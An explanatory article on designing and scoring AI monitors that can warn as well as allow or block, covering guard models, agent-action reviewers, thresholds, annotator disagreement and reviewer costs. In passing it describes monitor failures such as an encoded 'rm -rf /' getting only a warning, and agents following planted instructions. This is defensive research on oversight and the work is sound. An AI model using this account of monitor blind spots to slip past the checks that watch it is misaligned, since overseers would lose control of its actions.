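# Scoring the warning verdict of AI monitors: hedging, thresholds and human attention

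## Monitors that can warn as well as allow or block

An AI monitor is a system, usually a language model, that judges the inputs, outputs or actions of another AI system. A guard model is a model trained specifically for this job. Monitors became more important once companies began giving language models tools such as a command line, a browser, a mailbox or a database. An agent is a model that uses such tools over many steps, and each use of a tool is a tool call. A bad tool call can wipe a disk or publish a password, so the monitor reads the call, often with some of the conversation that led to it, and returns a verdict.

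The simplest monitors have two verdicts, allow and block. Many now have at least one more in between, such as a warning, a request for review, a question to the user or, in the guard model Qwen3Guard, the label "controversial". The term "warning verdict" covers all of these. How developers score a warning verdict during training or testing affects how often the monitor returns it and on which cases.

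### Before the action or after it

What a monitor can still prevent depends on when it runs. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a monitor for coding agents that runs before each action. Fixed rules settle 55% of the actions in the company's own traffic. A cheap, fast model then sends about 6% of all actions to a stronger model, which makes the final decision. Fewer than one action in a thousand is blocked. Apollo Research reserves this real-time check for harm that is instant and hard to undo, such as leaking private data to the public internet. If an agent overstates its research results, a slower check can come a few seconds or minutes later.

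OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so the agent does not wait for a verdict before it acts. The monitor can halt some conversations, but the action that raised the concern may already have finished, and halting does not reverse it. OpenAI tells developers to treat a flag as a sign that the agent's actions need review, not as proof that the agent went against its instructions. A flag therefore works much like a warning, although it is not called one.

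### One threshold for every case

Suppose a monitor estimates, for each of 1,000 tool calls, the probability p that the call does damage if it runs. The numbers in this example are invented, and harm is far more common than in ordinary traffic.

| Monitor's p | Calls | Harmful calls among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 900 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 18 |

This monitor is perfectly calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities match how often harm happens. Of the 80 calls at 0.25, 20 are harmful. If only four were, the monitor would be overstating the risk. But calibration alone does not make a monitor useful. A monitor that gave every call a probability of 0.047 would also be calibrated here, since 47 of the 1,000 calls are harmful, and it could not distinguish harmful calls from harmless ones.

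With only two verdicts, whoever runs the monitor has to pick a threshold and block everything above it. A threshold of 0.5 blocks the 20 calls at 0.90, including two harmless ones (false alarms), and lets 29 harmful calls through (misses). Lowering the threshold to 0.2 cuts the misses to nine but raises the false alarms to 62. Any threshold treats the 80 calls in the middle alike, so it either allows 20 harmful calls or blocks 60 harmless ones.

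A third verdict lets the monitor warn about those 80 calls instead of allowing or blocking them. If a warning pauses the call and asks a person, and that person judges well, they stop the 20 harmful calls and let the 60 harmless ones go ahead after a delay. There are still 62 false alarms, because a false alarm is any harmless action that the monitor warned about or blocked, but 60 of them now lead to a question instead of a refusal. If the warning only leaves a note while the call runs, the 20 harmful calls still do their damage.

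Some products whose monitors can only allow or block still have a third outcome, in which the agent stops and asks the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that approves or denies actions reaching outside the sandbox, the walled-off part of the machine where Codex may work freely. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Without the reviewer, a person would have faced all 720 requests, and human fatigue is one of the reasons Trębacz and colleagues give for building it.

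Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a comparable arrangement in its auto mode, where a classifier allows or blocks actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns users that the classifier may allow some risky actions, for instance where the user's intent is ambiguous, and block some harmless ones. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Except where a fixed rule forces a prompt, the number of blocks therefore determines when the user is asked, not how doubtful any one action looked.

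Deployed monitors do not always produce a probability p to put a threshold on. Watcher Live's models give each action a severity from 1 (entirely benign) to 10 (catastrophic for the organisation), and the user chooses the level at which blocking starts. Severity combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. Apollo Research has the monitor count harm that a harmless-looking step will probably lead to, as when an agent controlled by planted text is about to read a file of passwords. A severity of 6 therefore does not mean a 60% chance of harm, and counting how often harm follows would not show whether the score was right. Apollo Research uses "perfectly calibrated" to describe a model whose blocking rate jumps from 0% to 100% at the threshold, not one whose scores match how often harm occurs.

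### What the middle verdict sets off

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents an open-source filter that sits between an agent and its tools. It relies mostly on fixed rules, with a language model as an optional second opinion, and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. Under the paper's formal definition, "warn" is non-blocking, so the action still executes, just as it does after "allow". "Review" is an escalation, in which the action waits until a person or a second policy decides.

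In one of Yang's failure cases, the test command hid `rm -rf /`, an instruction to delete everything on the machine, inside character codes. The right verdict was "block", but AgentTrust returned "warn", which lets the command run. Consistent with the definition, Yang scores a warning as a miss if the action deserved a block and as a false alarm if the action was harmless.

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that a team at Oracle built for applications with one or more agents. The monitor has two kinds of warning, reflection and confirmation, between allow and block. Reflection blocks nothing but sends the agent feedback so that it can correct its course. Confirmation pauses the event until the user approves it.

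No model inside MAS-Guard picks among the four outcomes. Each check returns a yes or a no, and the application owner's settings determine which intervention follows a yes. When several checks fire on the same event, the most restrictive intervention applies. In the tested version, two of the checks on an agent's own activity looked for planted instructions, and a yes from either led to a block. A third looked for tool calls that the user had not intended, and a yes led to a request for confirmation. Confirmation was therefore triggered by the type of problem, not by a middling p. Kachuee and colleagues recommend confirmation for ambiguous or sensitive actions, but they instruct the check itself to treat ambiguous cases as "allow".

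Current products also separate being uncertain from asking a human. Dreadnode's *AgentJudge* documents a second language model that rules on each of an agent's tool calls with "allow", "deny" or "ask". The judge returns "ask" when the operator's rules require it for that type of action. In the preset for a standard penetration test (a break-in that the system's owner has authorised), for example, an attempt to gain control over a whole network domain needs the operator's approval. If the judge is just uncertain, it returns "deny". Cisco's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)* describes a trigger based on severity in DefenseClaw, where the agent pauses for an operator whenever a finding's severity clears a set level.

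All of these questions need someone to answer them. Google's *Policy engine* describes a rule system for the company's Gemini command-line agent in which `ask_user` becomes a denial when the session has no user. Similarly, Kachuee and colleagues did not simulate a user who could approve actions in the MAS-Guard experiments, so any action that triggered a confirmation request never ran. With GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent, MAS-Guard cut the share of successful attacks from 27.1% to 4.8%, and some of that reduction may come from unanswered confirmation requests. The experiments cannot show how well confirmation works when a real person has to decide.

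### How a score changes a monitor

A score is a number that a developer assigns to a verdict by comparing it with the right answer. Developers can change a monitor's behaviour by using scores as training rewards, using them to choose between versions of the monitor, or writing them into the prompt as the stakes of each verdict.

Scoring affects a monitor's behavior most directly through training. In reinforcement learning, the developer runs the monitor on many cases, scores each verdict, and adjusts the model's weights so that higher-scoring verdicts become more likely. If warnings score well on doubtful cases, the monitor will tend to warn more on similar cases, whether or not the developer wanted that.

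In selection, the developer tests several models, prompts or thresholds and keeps whichever scores best, without changing any weights. Apollo Research did this for Watcher Live. Kachuee and colleagues automated the process with an AI agent that repeatedly revised the prompt for each check, using a pool of 2,200 development examples. The agent aimed for the highest balanced accuracy (the average of the share of harmful cases caught and the share of harmless cases passed) while keeping false alarms to at most 1% of harmless cases. Each check answers only yes or no, so the score influences how often the check fires but not whether the system then asks or blocks, which the owner sets.

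Which monitor ranks higher can depend on the measure used. Dreadnode recommends GLM-5.2 as the judge for general use and Claude Opus 4.8 for high-stakes work. In its benchmark, Opus 4.8 caught 94% of violations and GLM-5.2 caught 87%, but GLM-5.2 had the higher F1 score (0.64 against 0.55). F1 balances the share of violations caught against the share of flags that are correct. These figures imply that about half of GLM-5.2's flags were correct, compared with about 39% of Opus 4.8's.

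A middle verdict makes such comparisons harder to interpret. Yang compared AgentTrust's rules alone with a version that also consulted DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, on everything the rules had not blocked. That version used the more severe of the two verdicts. On 300 test scenarios, adding the model cut misses from 5.4% to 0.8% of the cases that called for a block, but false alarms rose from 2.3% to 9.0% of the safe cases. Overall accuracy fell from 95.0% to 88.0%.

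Adding DeepSeek-V3 to the rules lowered accuracy mostly through errors that involve the middle verdicts, "warn" and "review". When the percentages are converted back into cases, total errors rise by 21, from 15 to 36. Six fewer misses and nine more false alarms account for a net increase of three. The other 18 must be cases whose right verdict was "warn", or cases to block that got "review" instead, because neither the miss rate nor the false-alarm rate counts those. Yang attributes the fall in accuracy to safe cases outnumbering dangerous ones, but the test set is nearly even, with 133 safe cases and 129 to block. A developer who chose by misses would take the version with the language model, while one who chose by accuracy would take the rules alone.

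An operator can also state the stakes in the monitor's prompt, for example by writing that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and leave the model to adjust its verdicts. This doesn't change the model's weights, and the operator can change the stakes again by editing the prompt. The prompts in these systems favor flagging or allowing in words, without giving numbers. Yang's prompt for the optional judge in AgentTrust includes the line "Only flag genuinely risky actions." When in doubt, MAS-Guard's checks allow the action, while Dreadnode's judge denies it. Apollo Research instead asks the model to rate severity and lets the user set the threshold.

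However a score is used, its effect depends on how many points it gives each verdict. For the 80 calls at 0.25, blocking is right a quarter of the time and allowing is right three-quarters of the time, while a warning earns the number of points the developer has chosen. Changing that number can change the best verdict for all 80 calls, even though the monitor's estimates of harm stay the same. The best verdict therefore depends on both the score and the monitor's estimate of harm, p.

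## Deciding what a warning means and labelling examples for it

The 80 calls at 0.25 in the worked example were doubtful because the monitor could not determine whether each one would do damage. A monitor can also return a warning when the effects of an action are clear, because the damage is small, organisations have different rules about it, or the decision belongs to somebody else. A developer has to choose among these meanings before scoring anything, since each needs different evidence that a warning was right.

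| What the warning means | Example action | What could score the warning |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor is unsure whether a harm is present | Running a downloaded install script, part of which is encoded | A later outcome: what the script does when it runs |
| The harm is certain but moderate | Deleting a build cache that takes a team 40 minutes to recreate | A severity grade from a written scale |
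| Reasonable policies disagree about the case | Collecting names and work email addresses from public web pages for a sales list | The distribution of annotators' labels |
| Someone else should decide | Discarding a user's saved changes that exist nowhere else | The downstream cost of asking, compared with not asking |

A tester can find out whether the install script steals anything by running it on an isolated machine and recording what happens. Repeating this over many scripts shows whether the ones that drew a warning did harm at a middling rate. The evidence from live use is less complete, because nobody learns what a stopped action would have done.

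If any loss counts as harm, deleting the cache has a p of 1, but we still have to judge how bad the loss is. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out a severity scale for chat content with five tiers, from benign to extreme. A language model proposed a tier for each item, two human annotators checked it, and a senior annotator settled any differences. The model and the humans agreed on 69.9% of user prompts and 63.2% of responses, so even a detailed scale leaves room for judgement. A grade does allow credit for near misses, though. In the severity part of the paper's training reward, if the right score is 50 out of 100, an estimate of 50 earns 2 points, 75 earns nothing and 100 loses 2.

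They also used the tiers to represent different policies. A strict policy allows only benign content, a moderate policy also allows the low tier, and a loose policy allows both the low and middle tiers. Middle-tier content is therefore unsafe under the first two policies and safe under the third. These policies disagree only because they tolerate different amounts of harm, but two companies could agree that the sales list does little harm and still have opposite rules about personal data.

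Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, measured harm and agreement separately by having 100 people rate each of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. An average rating can't separate moderate cases from contested ones, because an average of 50 can come from everyone answering 50 or from half answering 10 and half answering 90. The two kinds of case overlap a good deal, since ratings varied most for prompts at middle-to-high levels of harm. One prompt that divided people was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents.

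The discarded changes raise the question of who should decide. A monitor may be able to predict with certainty that the work will be lost, but only the user knows whether it matters. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, labelled 125 agent actions as "safe", "approval" or "blocked", and put a command of this kind under "approval". Allowing an action that needed approval carries a penalty of 5, while asking about it carries none. Asking about a safe action carries a penalty of 1, and allowing one that should have been blocked carries a penalty of 50. Turan chose these numbers rather than measuring them, and the labels are one person's judgements. Three reviewers simulated by a language model reached only moderate agreement on the same actions (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52). A fuller test would record the user's answer, how much the interruption disrupted their work, and what would have been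 lost without it.

### How Qwen built the label "controversial"

The best-documented middle label is "controversial", from the technical report on Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team (Qwen, 2025). The report defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness may depend on context, or that applications may disagree about. This is the policy meaning, but the report also calls safe, controversial and unsafe three "severity levels", which suggests that "controversial" means moderately harmful. How Qwen produced the label is a better guide to what it measures.

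Qwen started with more than 1.19 million training examples, some labelled by people and others by several Qwen models voting together. Few of the examples were controversial. To find more, the team used an effect it had noticed in early experiments, where the mix of safe and unsafe examples in the training data changed how permissive a guard model was. A model trained on twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones was more permissive than one trained on equal numbers, and some borderline cases moved from "unsafe" to "safe".

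The team then split the data into halves, A and B. It trained two models on half A with different mixes, a strict one that leaned towards "unsafe" and a loose one that leaned towards "safe", and tuned the mixes by checking how conservative or permissive the models were on a validation set. Both models then labelled half B. The team labelled an example "controversial" if the two models disagreed and otherwise used their shared label. It then repeated the process, training on B and labelling A, so that no model labelled an example it had trained on.

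In the report's text, the strict model gets the extra safe examples and the loose model gets the extra unsafe ones. This contradicts the early finding and is probably a slip. It doesn't affect the label, which depends only on whether the two models conflict.

The last step, label distillation, was meant to remove annotation errors. Qwen again split the data in two and used models trained on one part to correct the labels in the other, with the larger Qwen3-32B as the teacher. This raised average benchmark scores by about half a point to one point. Qwen then trained the final guard model on the resulting three-way labels with ordinary supervised learning.

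A simplified calculation shows which examples the two models would label differently. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples gives an example probability u of being labelled "unsafe", or odds of u/(1 − u). If the developer doubles the number of safe examples and changes nothing else, an ideal classifier's odds halve, so it labels the example "unsafe" only when the original odds were above 2, or u > 2/3. Doubling the unsafe examples instead doubles the odds, so it labels the example "unsafe" whenever u > 1/3. The two models disagree when u is between 1/3 and 2/3. Tripling instead of doubling widens this range to between 1/4 and 3/4. How much content counts as controversial therefore depends partly on the training mixes the developer picked.

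Here u is the chance that the training data's labels would class an example as unsafe, whereas p in the worked example was the chance that damage follows. An example can have a middling u because the datasets behind the labels follow different policies, or because the example was hard for the earlier models to classify. In both cases, "controversial" means that the example is close to the earlier models' boundary between safe and unsafe.

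The "controversial" label does not measure the finished guard's own uncertainty, because it is a class the guard learns in training. The guard can give "controversial" a 98% probability for one request, for instance because its training data included hundreds of similar requests. For the encoded install script, it can split almost all the probability about evenly between "safe" and "unsafe", and it then returns whichever is slightly ahead as a firm verdict.

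The label lets an operator choose whether to count controversial content as unsafe (the strict reading) or safe (the loose reading). The Qwen team found that the strict reading suited some public datasets better and the loose reading suited others. The datasets differed more over user prompts than over responses. The team suspects that some dataset creators label borderline prompts as safe because they assume the model will answer safely, while others label them as unsafe so that they are blocked before the model answers.

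*OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents a competing system with an adjustable threshold, objects that Qwen3Guard returns text labels and so gives the operator two settings instead of a continuous range. Qwen3Guard's weights are public, so an operator could still read off the probability that the model assigns to each label, much as Ding and colleagues did with open guard models that answer "safe" or "unsafe". For "controversial", though, that probability would measure the model's confidence in the label rather than how likely the content is to do harm.

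### What an exact match rewards

The simplest score for a three-way label gives one point when the monitor's verdict matches the label and zero otherwise. If the monitor assigns probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃ to the annotators having chosen "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", the expected score of each verdict is the probability of the matching label. The monitor therefore does best by returning the most likely label, so it should warn when q₂ is the largest of the three, regardless of the probability of harm.

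For the install script, that can discourage a sensible warning. Annotators who have decoded the script will label it safe or unsafe. A monitor that can't decode it might reasonably set q₁ and q₃ to 0.5 and q₂ to zero. A warning then scores zero, while guessing between allow and block scores 0.5 on average. For the sales list, the monitor may be 95% sure that annotators chose "controversial", so a warning has an expected score of 0.95. The score trains the monitor to predict which cases annotators labelled controversial, so it rewards warnings based on the monitor's own doubt only if the annotators shared that doubt.

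Exact-match scoring also ignores the order of the labels. If an agent is about to wipe a disk, "allow" and "warn" both score zero, even if a warning would have paused the command and let a person stop it.

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, report exact-match results on TS-Bench, a collection of agents' tool calls with the labels 0.0 (safe), 0.5 (controversial or potentially unsafe) and 1.0 (significantly unsafe). They assembled it from four older datasets, and the meaning of 0.5 changes from one to the next:

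- In calls from AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious requests, 0.5 marks a call that serves a malicious request without using an explicitly harmful tool. When a user wants a fake video of two politicians to pass off as real, making the video is 0.5 and posting it is 1.0.
- In calls from Agent Security Bench, 0.5 marks a call to an attacker's tool that does no severe damage. One example is an agent that follows an injected instruction to retrieve a named patient's psychological data.
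- AgentDojo, a test of planted instructions, supplied some calls that served the attacker but changed nothing in the environment. Mou and colleagues considered their effects ambiguous and left them out of the test set, so no AgentDojo call there has the label 0.5.
- For malicious requests in AgentAlign, which supplied training examples, people found it hard to choose between 0.5 and 1.0. Three language models voted instead, and human checks agreed with 90.38% of the labels in the final selection.

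The prompt that Mou and colleagues gave to general-purpose models describes 0.5 differently, as a harmless action that carries risks because it helps complete a malicious request, "or there is controversy".

To match such labels, a monitor has to learn the convention behind each dataset. On the AgentHarm calls, answering 0.5 every time would match 315 of 731 labels (43.1%). Two small general models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each matched about 45%, and GPT-4o matched 58.1%. TS-Guard, which Mou and colleagues trained on labels of this kind, matched 79.9%. Its lead shows that it had learned to recognise steps towards a malicious goal, but is weak evidence about whether it warns when in doubt, because the labels did not record doubt.

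Exact matching is harsher on the AgentDojo calls, where 0.5 was never the right label. GPT-4o's published accuracy and recall imply that it answered 0.5 on 362 of the 1,220 calls, 359 of them safe and three unsafe. Exact matching counted all 362 as errors. A score based on outcomes would at least separate the 359 needless warnings from the three about real attacks.

If annotators see only what the monitor saw and label all 80 calls at 0.25 "controversial", a monitor that always warns matches every label. If they know what happened, they label 20 of the calls unsafe and 60 safe. The same warnings then match none of the labels, and allowing every call matches 60. When the only labels are safe and unsafe, "warn" is never the correct answer, so the developer has to decide separately how many points a warning earns when harm follows and how many when it doesn't.

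### Why annotators disagree

If a warning is supposed to mean that reasonable people or policies disagree, a split vote among annotators isn't enough to justify one, because some splits come from mistakes. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes of disagreement and match each with a remedy. An annotator may misunderstand the task, for instance by judging the user's prompt instead of the model's response, and better training and quality control can fix that. The written policy may be ambiguous, as when a ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether a teacher may quote some, and the developer should clarify the wording. Or people may hold different values, in which case the developer has to decide whose views count and how. A majority vote doesn't show which of these caused the split. Oesterling and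 colleagues concede that ambiguity and difference of values can be hard to separate, since clarifying a rule often means favouring one set of values over another.

Asking annotators to explain every label is expensive, and their explanations may not match how they decided. Oesterling and colleagues instead fit a small model to each annotator's past labels. It checks a text for 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, and learns which concepts or combinations lead that annotator to answer "unsafe". When the annotators were language models, the small models predicted more than 80% of their labels. Comparing the rules learned for two annotators can show whether one of them is judging the wrong part of the conversation.

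Clearer definitions can remove a lot of disagreement, at least among machines. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compares three human annotators with three language models that read the same detailed written definitions. On conversations about non-violent crime, the humans were not unanimous about intent in 301 cases per 1,000, and the models in 84. For harassment, the figures were close, at 43 and 38. The paper also found two systematic kinds of human error among the cases where the human and machine majorities differed. But the models learn from similar data and may make the same mistakes, so their lower figure doesn't establish that the extra human disagreement was all error.

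Experts do not always agree either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on the therapeutic appropriateness of generative AI, and traces their disagreement to different professional frameworks and norms. Better instructions could tell the psychiatrists which framework to apply, but the people writing the instructions would then be choosing the answer.

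When annotators can only answer yes or no, their answers also may not show whether they disagree with each other or each find both answers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study cases in which one person considers more than one answer reasonable in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Suppose two groups rate whether a message is toxic. In the first group, half the people are sure it is and half are sure it isn't. In the second, everyone thinks both answers are defensible and picks one at random. Both groups produce a 50–50 split. If the form adds a "maybe" option and tells annotators to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable, the first group still splits 50–50 between yes and no, while the second answers "maybe" every time.

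More generally, Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people answer, forced choices reveal which sets of answers people find reasonable only if the task is fully specified, meaning that it tells raters what to do when several answers seem right. An undefined middle option would not be enough, since an annotator might use it for moderate harm or because the case took too long to read.

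Forced choices can also lead a developer to pick the wrong automated judge, because models and people may resolve the same ambiguity differently. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validation against forced choices could select a judge that performed as much as 31% worse than the one their method selected. They did not have the raters' full sets of reasonable answers for these tasks, so they varied the assumed link between those sets and the recorded choices, and 31% was the largest gap under those assumptions.

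### When to keep every label

Keeping the whole distribution of labels makes most sense when several operators with different policies will use the same monitor. Suppose 30 of 100 annotators consider the sales list unsafe. One operator may want to flag anything that at least 20% of people object to, while another flags only what at least 60% object to. Both can apply their threshold to the stored figure of 30%. A majority label of "safe" is wrong for the first operator, and neither operator can tell from the label "controversial" whether to flag the list. Guerdan and colleagues argue similarly that whoever uses the ratings should decide how to resolve an unclear case, so annotators should mark every answer they find reasonable. This takes more effort per example. If a developer already has a large set of forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answer for a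 small sample. In their experiments, 100 examples were enough to recover most of the benefit.

Estimating how opinions are distributed takes more than a handful of annotators. If annotators are evenly divided on a case, three chosen at random will all agree a quarter of the time. If 90% of annotators agree, three chosen at random will split 27% of the time. A rule that labels every split among three annotators "controversial" would therefore miss many divided cases and include many where almost everyone agrees.

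When the operator's policy is known in advance, the developer can give it to the monitor as an input and may not need a "controversial" label at all. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) takes this approach with images. It records what an image contains and applies each policy as an executable rule, so the same image can be safe under one policy and unsafe under another, but each policy gives a definite label. In these tests, current models often recognised the risky content but did not consistently change their verdict when the policy changed. A developer who drops the "controversial" label therefore has to check that the monitor follows the policy it receives.

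Some disputed cases have a correct answer that doesn't depend on how many people agree with it. Turan excludes bank fraud from the study's argument about contested labels because investigators can eventually find out whether a payment was fraudulent, and a bank can score its people and its software against the result. The install script is a similar case. Ten annotators might split five to five over it, but if it sends a password to a stranger when it runs, the five who called it safe were wrong.

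## Working out when a warning is worth its cost

If a warning means that the monitor is unsure whether an action will do harm, an operator can decide when to use one by comparing the expected loss from each verdict. The operator has to do this before scoring the monitor, to know which verdicts to reward. The same method covers a case like the user's discarded changes if p is the probability that the user would object.

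C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for when a machine that reads printed characters, such as the numerals on cheques, should reject a character and leave it to a person. The work appeared in two papers that Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. In the 1957 paper, Chow gave each kind of mistake its own weight, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less damage than reading it as a nine. In the 1970 paper, Chow gave all mistakes the same weight and reached a simpler rule, which is to reject a character whenever its most likely reading has a probability below 1 − t, where t is the weight of a rejection divided by the weight of a mistake.

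### The cost of each verdict

M is the cost of a miss, F the cost of blocking a harmless action, and r the cost of one review. We assume for now that every warning is escalated to a reviewer who is always right, and that correct firm verdicts cost nothing. The last column uses M = 100, F = 10 and r = 1, in any unit the operator chooses.

| Verdict | Average cost | Cost at p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
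| Allow | pM | 25 |
| Block | (1 − p)F | 7.5 |
| Escalate | r | 1 |

Escalating has a lower expected loss than allowing when p is above r/M, and a lower expected loss than blocking when p is below 1 − r/F. The warning range is the interval between these two values, which runs from 0.01 to 0.90 with the numbers above.

A monitor with only two verdicts would have a single threshold, where allowing and blocking cost the same. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), which deals with alerts in security operations centres, gives this threshold as F/(M + F), or 0.09 here. At that point either verdict costs MF/(M + F), about 9.1, which is the most that a review can be worth. If r is higher, there is no warning range. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, derived the same limit for classifiers that can decline to answer.

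The limit is always below F, the cost of a needless block, because the operator can block instead of asking. This holds even if the review is perfect and however bad a miss would be. If M and F are equal, the limit is half the cost of a mistake, which is why Chow's 1970 rule never rejects in a two-way choice when t is above 1/2.

In the worked example, a two-way monitor with a threshold of 0.09 allows the 900 calls at 0.01 and blocks the other 100. Its nine misses cost 900 and its 62 needless blocks cost 620, for a total of 1,520. Escalating the 80 calls at 0.25 removes 600 in needless blocks and adds 80 in reviews, so the total falls to 1,000. The remaining 920 calls lie exactly on the edges of the warning range, where a review costs the same as the better of allowing and blocking.

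Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, measured a similar saving on a very different problem, predicting which days the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. They chose illustrative costs of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert review. Using a classifier with a single threshold adjusted for these costs, the total cost was 0.596 a day. Applying Chow's rule to the classifier's own confidence sent 31% of days to an expert and reduced the cost to 0.416 a day.

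### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Doctors choose in much the same way between doing nothing, ordering a test and starting treatment. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds, with testing the best choice between them. The thresholds depend partly on how reliable the test is, just as a monitor's warning range depends partly on how reliable the reviewer is.

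Suppose the reviewer approves a share a of the harmful actions and never rejects a harmless one. Escalating then costs r + apM, because some of the harm gets through after the review. The warning range becomes

r / ((1 − a)M) < p < (F − r) / (F + aM).

If the reviewer misses 30% of harmful actions, the range of probabilities where escalating is best shrinks from 0.01–0.90 to 0.014–0.225. Above 0.225, blocking is better. For the 80 calls at 0.25, escalating now costs 8.5 per call on average, while blocking costs 7.5. Escalating these calls is better only if the reviewer misses fewer than 26% of the harmful ones.

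This reviewer would still be right about 92.5% of the 80 calls, while blocking them all would be right about only 25%. Blocking is still the better choice because one miss is as bad as ten needless blocks. Accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to whether a reviewer is worth consulting. Yu and colleagues prove that sending a set of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy exactly when the reviewer is right more often than the model on those cases, and in their data the break-even point was about 93%. When some errors are worse than others, an operator has to compare the consequences as well as the accuracy.

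Reviewers who reject harmless calls narrow the range for escalation at both ends. If the same reviewer also rejects 5% of harmless calls, the range becomes 0.021 to 0.215. The lower end moves proportionally more because nearly all the calls there are harmless, and each review now has a small chance of stopping one.

The reviewer can also be another model. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior agent that can pass its work to a senior one. Any wrong answer has the same cost L, and escalating has a cost γ. If the senior is right with probability q, the junior should escalate finished work when its own chance of being right is below q − γ/L. With q = 0.9 and γ/L = 0.05, the threshold is 0.85. It is lower when the senior is less reliable or the cost of escalating is higher.

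Published break-even points depend heavily on the costs used to calculate them. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) reports that, under its standard settings, human review saved money only when reviewers' error rate was below 18%. As the penalty for a miss rose from 5 to 50, the highest review cost worth paying rose from 0.82 to 4.35. These break-even points would not apply to a monitor with different costs.

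### Limiting the number of reviews

A warning range can be right for each action and still produce more reviews than people can handle. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a 1% false-alarm rate means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. Turan models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as escalations accumulate, so a long queue can make each review less useful.

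One remedy is to add a fixed amount to the real cost of every review, and to raise that amount until the number of reviews fits the time available. Nobody actually pays the added amount, which accounts for the other actions the reviewer could have looked at instead. If a review really costs 1 and the operator adds 4, r becomes 5, and with a perfect reviewer the warning range narrows from 0.01–0.90 to 0.05–0.50.

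As the price rises further, the range narrows toward 0.09, not 0.5. A review at 0.09 saves about 8.1 compared with the better firm verdict, one at 0.25 saves 6.5, and one at 0.50 saves only 4. Whether the action is harmful is most uncertain at 0.50, but with these costs blocking is clearly better than allowing, so the reviewer's answer is worth less. Yu and colleagues prove the general result that if people can review only k cases, the operator should pick the k with the largest expected savings. Each further review then saves no more than the one before.

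Ranking works when the operator has a batch of cases to sort. A live monitor has to decide before it sees the next action, so a penalty for each warning is easier to apply. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses a reward for abstaining to control how often a language model abandons a line of reasoning.

Pietraszek notes that if cases arrive at a steady rate, the largest share people can review is their working speed divided by the arrival rate. If 1,000 calls arrive each hour and reviewers can handle 40, they can see 4% of them. In the worked example, they could check only half of the 80 calls at a probability of 0.25. The monitor should block the other 40, since blocking has a lower expected loss than allowing at that probability. A system that lets actions through whenever the queue is full would have an expected loss of 25 on each of those calls instead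 of 7.5.

### Warnings that let the action run

A non-blocking warning, such as AgentTrust's "warn", needs its own calculation because the harm may happen anyway. If reading the warning costs w and leads somebody to prevent or undo a share s of the harm, the average cost is w + (1 − s)pM. This has the same form as the cost of a reviewer who never rejects harmless actions and misses a share 1 − s of the harmful ones.

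With w = 0.5 and s = 0.2, a non-blocking warning is better than either allowing or blocking when p is between 0.025 and 0.106. For a call with p = 0.25, the warning costs 20.5, nearly three times as much as blocking. If the damage is instant and permanent, as with a command that wipes a disk, s is zero and a warning costs more than silently allowing the action. The record the warning leaves may help a later investigation, but the calculation would need a separate term for that benefit.

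If a monitor can both escalate and issue non-blocking warnings, and the reviewer is perfect, the warnings are worth having only when w/s is below r. With the figures above, w/s is 2.5 and r is 1, so the operator should escalate instead. If warnings were quick enough to read that w was only 0.1, w/s would be 0.5. It would then be best to allow below 0.005, give a non-blocking warning from there up to about 0.011, and escalate above that. Non-blocking warnings therefore suit unlikely harms that somebody can still reverse, provided the warnings take very little time to read.

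*Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) extends the medical treatment threshold to treatments that sometimes fail. For a monitor, the equivalent of a treatment's success rate is the share of harm that each verdict prevents in practice. The operator can measure this by checking what people did after a warning.

### A test in content moderation

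Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, assign dollar costs to reviews and mistakes in content moderation. In their system, a language model judges whether a text or video falls into a category such as hate or violence. It can also answer that the evidence is inconclusive or that the category's definition does not settle the case. They propose sending cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and using those the definition does not settle to improve the written policy.

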